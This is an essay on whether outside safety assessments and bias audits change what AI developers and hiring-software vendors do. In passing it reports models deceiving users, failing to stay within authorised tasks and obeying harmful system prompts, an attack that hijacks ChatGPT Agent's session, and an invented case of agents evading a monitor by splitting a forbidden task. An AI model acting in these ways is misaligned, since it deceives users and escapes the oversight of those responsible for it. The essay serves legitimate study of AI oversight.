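The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, surveyed seven companies for its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). The survey included six questions on outside testing before release, and the institute published answers from three companies. OpenAI said it had commissioned tests and named the testers. xAI said it had commissioned none. Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, ticked "yes" but explained that it *intended* to share its model with evaluators, whom it preferred not to name. It also said an evaluator had had access for more than three weeks. Outsiders can't check Zhipu AI's answer, and xAI's "no" is more useful to them.

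The institute's December 2025 edition graded eight companies on broad subjects such as risk assessment. The grades don't show how many assessors each company hired.

Brundage and colleagues relied on published work and their own experience, and gave descriptions instead of counts. Their view is well informed but isn't fully independent of the index, because its leader, Rishi Bommasani, also contributed to their paper.

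| Developer | Named contracted evaluators in the 2025 index? | Answer to the 2025 survey | Description by Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Commissioned tests, testers named | Ongoing relationships with assessors |
| Anthropic | Yes | None published | Ongoing relationships with assessors |
| Google | No | None published | Uses outsiders but gives less public detail |
| Meta | No | None published | Variable |
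| xAI | No | Commissioned none | Variable |
| Zhipu AI | Not scored | "Yes", testers unnamed | Knew of no outside tests before release of any Chinese system |

Brundage and colleagues found that assessors with non-public information looked mostly at biological, chemical, nuclear and hacking risks and at deception by models. The researchers knew of no outside assessment that explicitly examined a company's safety culture.

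Coverage of any one area can be thin. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists one private assessor of OpenAI's o3 model in each of three areas. METR tested what the model could do on its own, Apollo Research tested it for deception, and Pattern Labs tested its hacking ability. The report lists no private assessor for biology, although the US and British government institutes tested the model in that area.

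Anthropic's list for Claude 4 is longer. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* includes work by Apollo on sabotage, red teaming by the consultancy Deloitte, and a study by Eleos AI Research of whether the model might have interests of its own. SecureBio and Faculty also appear, but they helped develop biological tests, which isn't the same as independently assessing the results, so counting the names would overstate how many outsiders had judged the model.

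Neither company got the index's separate point for disclosing the terms, including any payment, of outside tests done before release, but IBM did. The published scores imply that Writer, which sells AI to businesses, was the only other company to get it. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* says IBM pays two firms, Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer, to attack some of its models before release and report the results to IBM, which has no control over them. When operators of public leaderboards test a model early, IBM can decline to have the scores published, so it could keep a bad result private even though its own index score, 95 out of 100, is the highest in the index's history.

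These figures are already out of date. Google and Meta took part in METR's four-company assessment in early 2026, and by the end of that year Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to embedded assessments. Counting has also become harder because companies are less willing to provide information. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 submitted reports, but only 30% of those contacted in 2025 did.

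### An older record: audits of hiring software

Frontier assessments are new, but companies that sell hiring software have commissioned audits for longer. Their experience from 2020 to 2025 shows what can happen once audits become useful for publicity or required by law. Hiring software is easier to audit than a frontier model in one respect, because an auditor can compare how often it recommends men and women, or people of different races.

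HireVue sells software that scores job applicants' recorded video interviews. In January 2021 it publicised an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, mathematician Cathy O'Neil's firm, and quoted the audit's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." Alex Engler, then a researcher at Brookings, read the report and wrote in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021) that it examined one narrow use, a ready-made test for people early in their careers. It did not cover the analysis of applicants' faces, the feature that had drawn the most criticism. A reader of the publicity could easily have thought the auditor had cleared all of HireVue's products.

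The audit played at most a small part in HireVue's decision to drop facial analysis, which the company announced at the same time. HireVue had already stopped using facial analysis in new assessments early in 2020. It said its own research had found that analysis of applicants' words had become much better at predicting job performance, so analyzing their faces added little. Public criticism may also have influenced the decision, since a privacy group had complained to US regulators in 2019.

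Pymetrics had job applicants play short computer games and compared their play with that of an employer's successful staff. It paid Northeastern University about $104,000 for an audit. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the audit. University researchers and pymetrics employees wrote the paper together and also agreed on the audit's questions. Among other things, the auditors checked whether the code applied the *four-fifths rule*, a US guideline for spotting possible discrimination. Under this rule, if a tool recommends 50% of men, it should recommend at least 40% (four-fifths of 50%) of women.

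The auditors found that pymetrics did apply the four-fifths rule as it claimed. They had access to the source code, which few critics of hiring software ever get, and the published paper shows exactly what they asked. But they did not investigate whether the games pick out people who will be good at the job. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would usually satisfy the rule too. Working out the questions with the company probably made the audit more precise but also narrower, leaving out a question that applicants and employers care about a great deal.

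### New York's missing audits

New York City has required such audits since July 2023, when it began enforcing Local Law 144. An employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check it for bias within the year before use, publish a summary, and notify candidates. The law doesn't require the employer to stop using a tool that does badly in the audit.

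For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, a researcher at Cornell University, and his colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

These numbers don't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule people's decisions. Each employer decides whether its use of a tool meets this definition. A company might score every applicant with software, have a manager glance at the scores, and conclude that it needs no audit.

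An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, uses one in a way the law doesn't cover, or is breaking the law. The study's term for this is "null compliance". Compliance among the 391 employers could be anywhere from under 5%, if all of them used covered tools, to 100%, if only the 18 with published audits did. Employers' discretion over whether the law covers them also creates a bad incentive, because an employer that expects an embarrassing result can give its managers slightly more say and declare itself exempt.

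The State Comptroller, who audits New York's public bodies, later examined how the city was enforcing the law. According to the December 2025 report, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 cases of potential non-compliance. The department mostly waited for complaints and had received two in two years. About three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about the law did not reach the right department.

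The gap between one case and 17 is good evidence of weak enforcement, but even the state's auditors could often say only that a violation was possible. Enforcement would be easier if every employer had to publish either an audit or a signed statement explaining why it didn't need one. A missing document would then be a violation in itself, and investigators could try to disprove a statement they suspected was false.

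Under California's disclosure rule for new frontier models, a company that used no outside evaluators should have to say so, but the public still wouldn't learn whether any evaluators had found anything.

### Changes that outsiders caused

The clearest effects of commissioned assessments at frontier developers are changes to the developers' documents. METR's reviews led Anthropic to correct its 2025 account of how it had trained a model and to revise its report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR expected further corrections in May 2026. It published or described its objections, so readers can match some of them to the changes.

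These corrections were useful, especially the one about training, because the company had not noticed that error itself. But people were already using the models, and none of the reviews delayed a release.

An outside review can also change how a company tests a model, as it did with OpenAI's gpt-oss. Altman postponed its release in July 2025, saying the company needed time for more safety tests. The assessors may have contributed to the delay, but there is no public evidence that they did.

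Fixes to safeguards can be easier to trace. OpenAI describes one in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

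The link between CAISI's findings and the company's fixes is very well documented, although the account comes from the company. CAISI is a government body, so this wasn't a commissioned assessment in the usual sense, but a private security firm could have found the same flaws. Fixes to security flaws are easy to check because the assessor can demonstrate an attack, engineers can repair the flaw, and both can then try the attack again. There is no similarly quick way to test whether a company has fixed a model that seems too willing to deceive people.

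### Releases that stopped or changed

Claude Opus 4 is the case that comes closest to an outsider stopping a release. Anthropic contracted Apollo Research to test an early version, saying it wanted to reduce blind spots in its own assessment. Apollo advised against deploying that version. Anthropic trained the model further and released it in May 2025.

It is unclear whether Apollo prevented the release of a dangerous model. Developers rarely release an early version unchanged, and Anthropic was also investigating a related fault in early versions, which were too ready to obey harmful system prompts (the standing instructions that a business gives a model). Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) says the company had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning data that contained such prompts, and that it needed several changes to training to fix the problem. Anthropic might have made the same repairs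 without Apollo, or fewer. Apollo's advice at least gave the company an independent reason not to dismiss its own test results.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was a much clearer case of a company holding back a model. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it after internal safety tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters on 28 September (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

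This is good evidence that safety tests can stop a valuable product, but the reported tests were OpenAI's own. Outside assessors may still have helped to raise the standard the model failed. The decision came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, which METR and Redwood Research had investigated, and about two weeks after Altman promised to let assessors in. These events may well have made OpenAI's staff more cautious, but that is only a plausible guess without a record of what they would have accepted in June.

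Apollo's inconclusive three-day test of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, also shows why a company's own tests may have more influence. An inconclusive result gives executives little basis for a decision. OpenAI's staff could test the model for as long as they had it, and they knew which results the company had agreed to treat as a failure.

Anthropic itself disclosed two serious problems, with no public sign that an assessor was involved. One was a gap in its bioweapon filters, which The Next Web reports affected 133 million exchanges with contractors. The other was its models' unintended internet access. Both cases show that serious problems can occur outside the subjects that assessors have been asked to examine.

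There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer cancelling a release because a commissioned assessor objected. This is weaker evidence against assessments than it may seem. Most assessments have been short, many have come late, and the contracts often keep the details secret. A company that postponed a launch by a month after a bad report would also have little reason to disclose the delay.

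### Why it is hard to tell what caused a change

A company and its assessor usually test a model during the same few weeks. If both notice that the model lies to users, the company will probably fix the problem regardless of what the assessor reports. Identifying the assessor's contribution requires knowing what the company would have done without the assessment, and companies normally don't record that.

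A company's later account may not settle whether an assessment changed its decision. A company that wants to look open to criticism can credit the assessor for a change it had already planned, while one that wants to look competent can say it already knew about the problem. Employees may also misremember which meeting changed their minds.

An assessment can prompt improvements that don't appear in its findings. For example, engineers who learn that an assessor will arrive in March might spend February repairing the monitoring system. The assessor would then report that the monitoring works well, and a count of findings would miss the repair that the assessment prompted.

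Comparing companies doesn't help much either. OpenAI and Anthropic commission more outside work than most developers and also publish more about their failures. That might be because assessors find failures, because companies that care about safety do both, or because these two build the models most likely to cause trouble. The Gujarat pollution trial could separate explanations like these because it randomly assigned hundreds of factories to different audit systems, but there are too few frontier developers for a similar trial.

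### A record that would show the effect

A developer could make it possible to tell whether an assessment found new problems or changed its decisions by writing down its plans before it reads the assessor's report. It would list the problems it already knows about, the fixes it intends to make and the planned release date, then give a sealed copy to its board or another third party. Afterwards, the assessor would add an entry for each finding. The table gives an invented example.

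| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | The monitor misses agents that divide a forbidden task among several accounts |
| Already on the company's list? | No |
| Assessor's severity rating | High |
| Date reported | 10 February |
| Plan before the report | Release on 1 March with the existing monitor |
| Response | New detection rule; release moved to 15 March |
| Person responsible | Head of safeguards |
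| Retest by the assessor | 2 of 50 attacks still succeed, down from 31 |

Here the assessor could reasonably claim credit for the new rule and the two-week delay. If the company had already listed the problem, with a repair due on 20 February, the assessor could claim only to have confirmed it. Because some findings will be wrong, a company should also record which ones it rejects and why, as OpenAI did with the suggestions about gpt-oss.

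Much of this could be public without revealing how to attack the system. A summary might say that an assessor reported ten problems, of which five were new to the company, and that the company fixed three of the new ones before release. The assessor should rate the severity of each problem. Otherwise a company could fix three minor errors in its policy, ignore two dangerous faults, and report that it had dealt with most of the findings.

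The lists would also help to estimate how many problems both teams missed. Suppose the company's staff found 20 problems and the assessor, working separately, found ten, five of which were also on the company's list. The assessor then found a quarter of the company's 20. If it was equally good at finding the other problems, its ten are about a quarter of the total, so there are about 40. Together the two teams found 25 different problems, which leaves about 15 that nobody has found.

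The overlap between two teams' lists of problems can be used to estimate how many problems both teams missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. The estimate is rough when the lists are short, and it depends on the two teams working independently. If both tend to find the easy problems, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. It would be especially misleading if the assessor tested only claims the company wrote, because neither team would then look for problems the company had not thought of.
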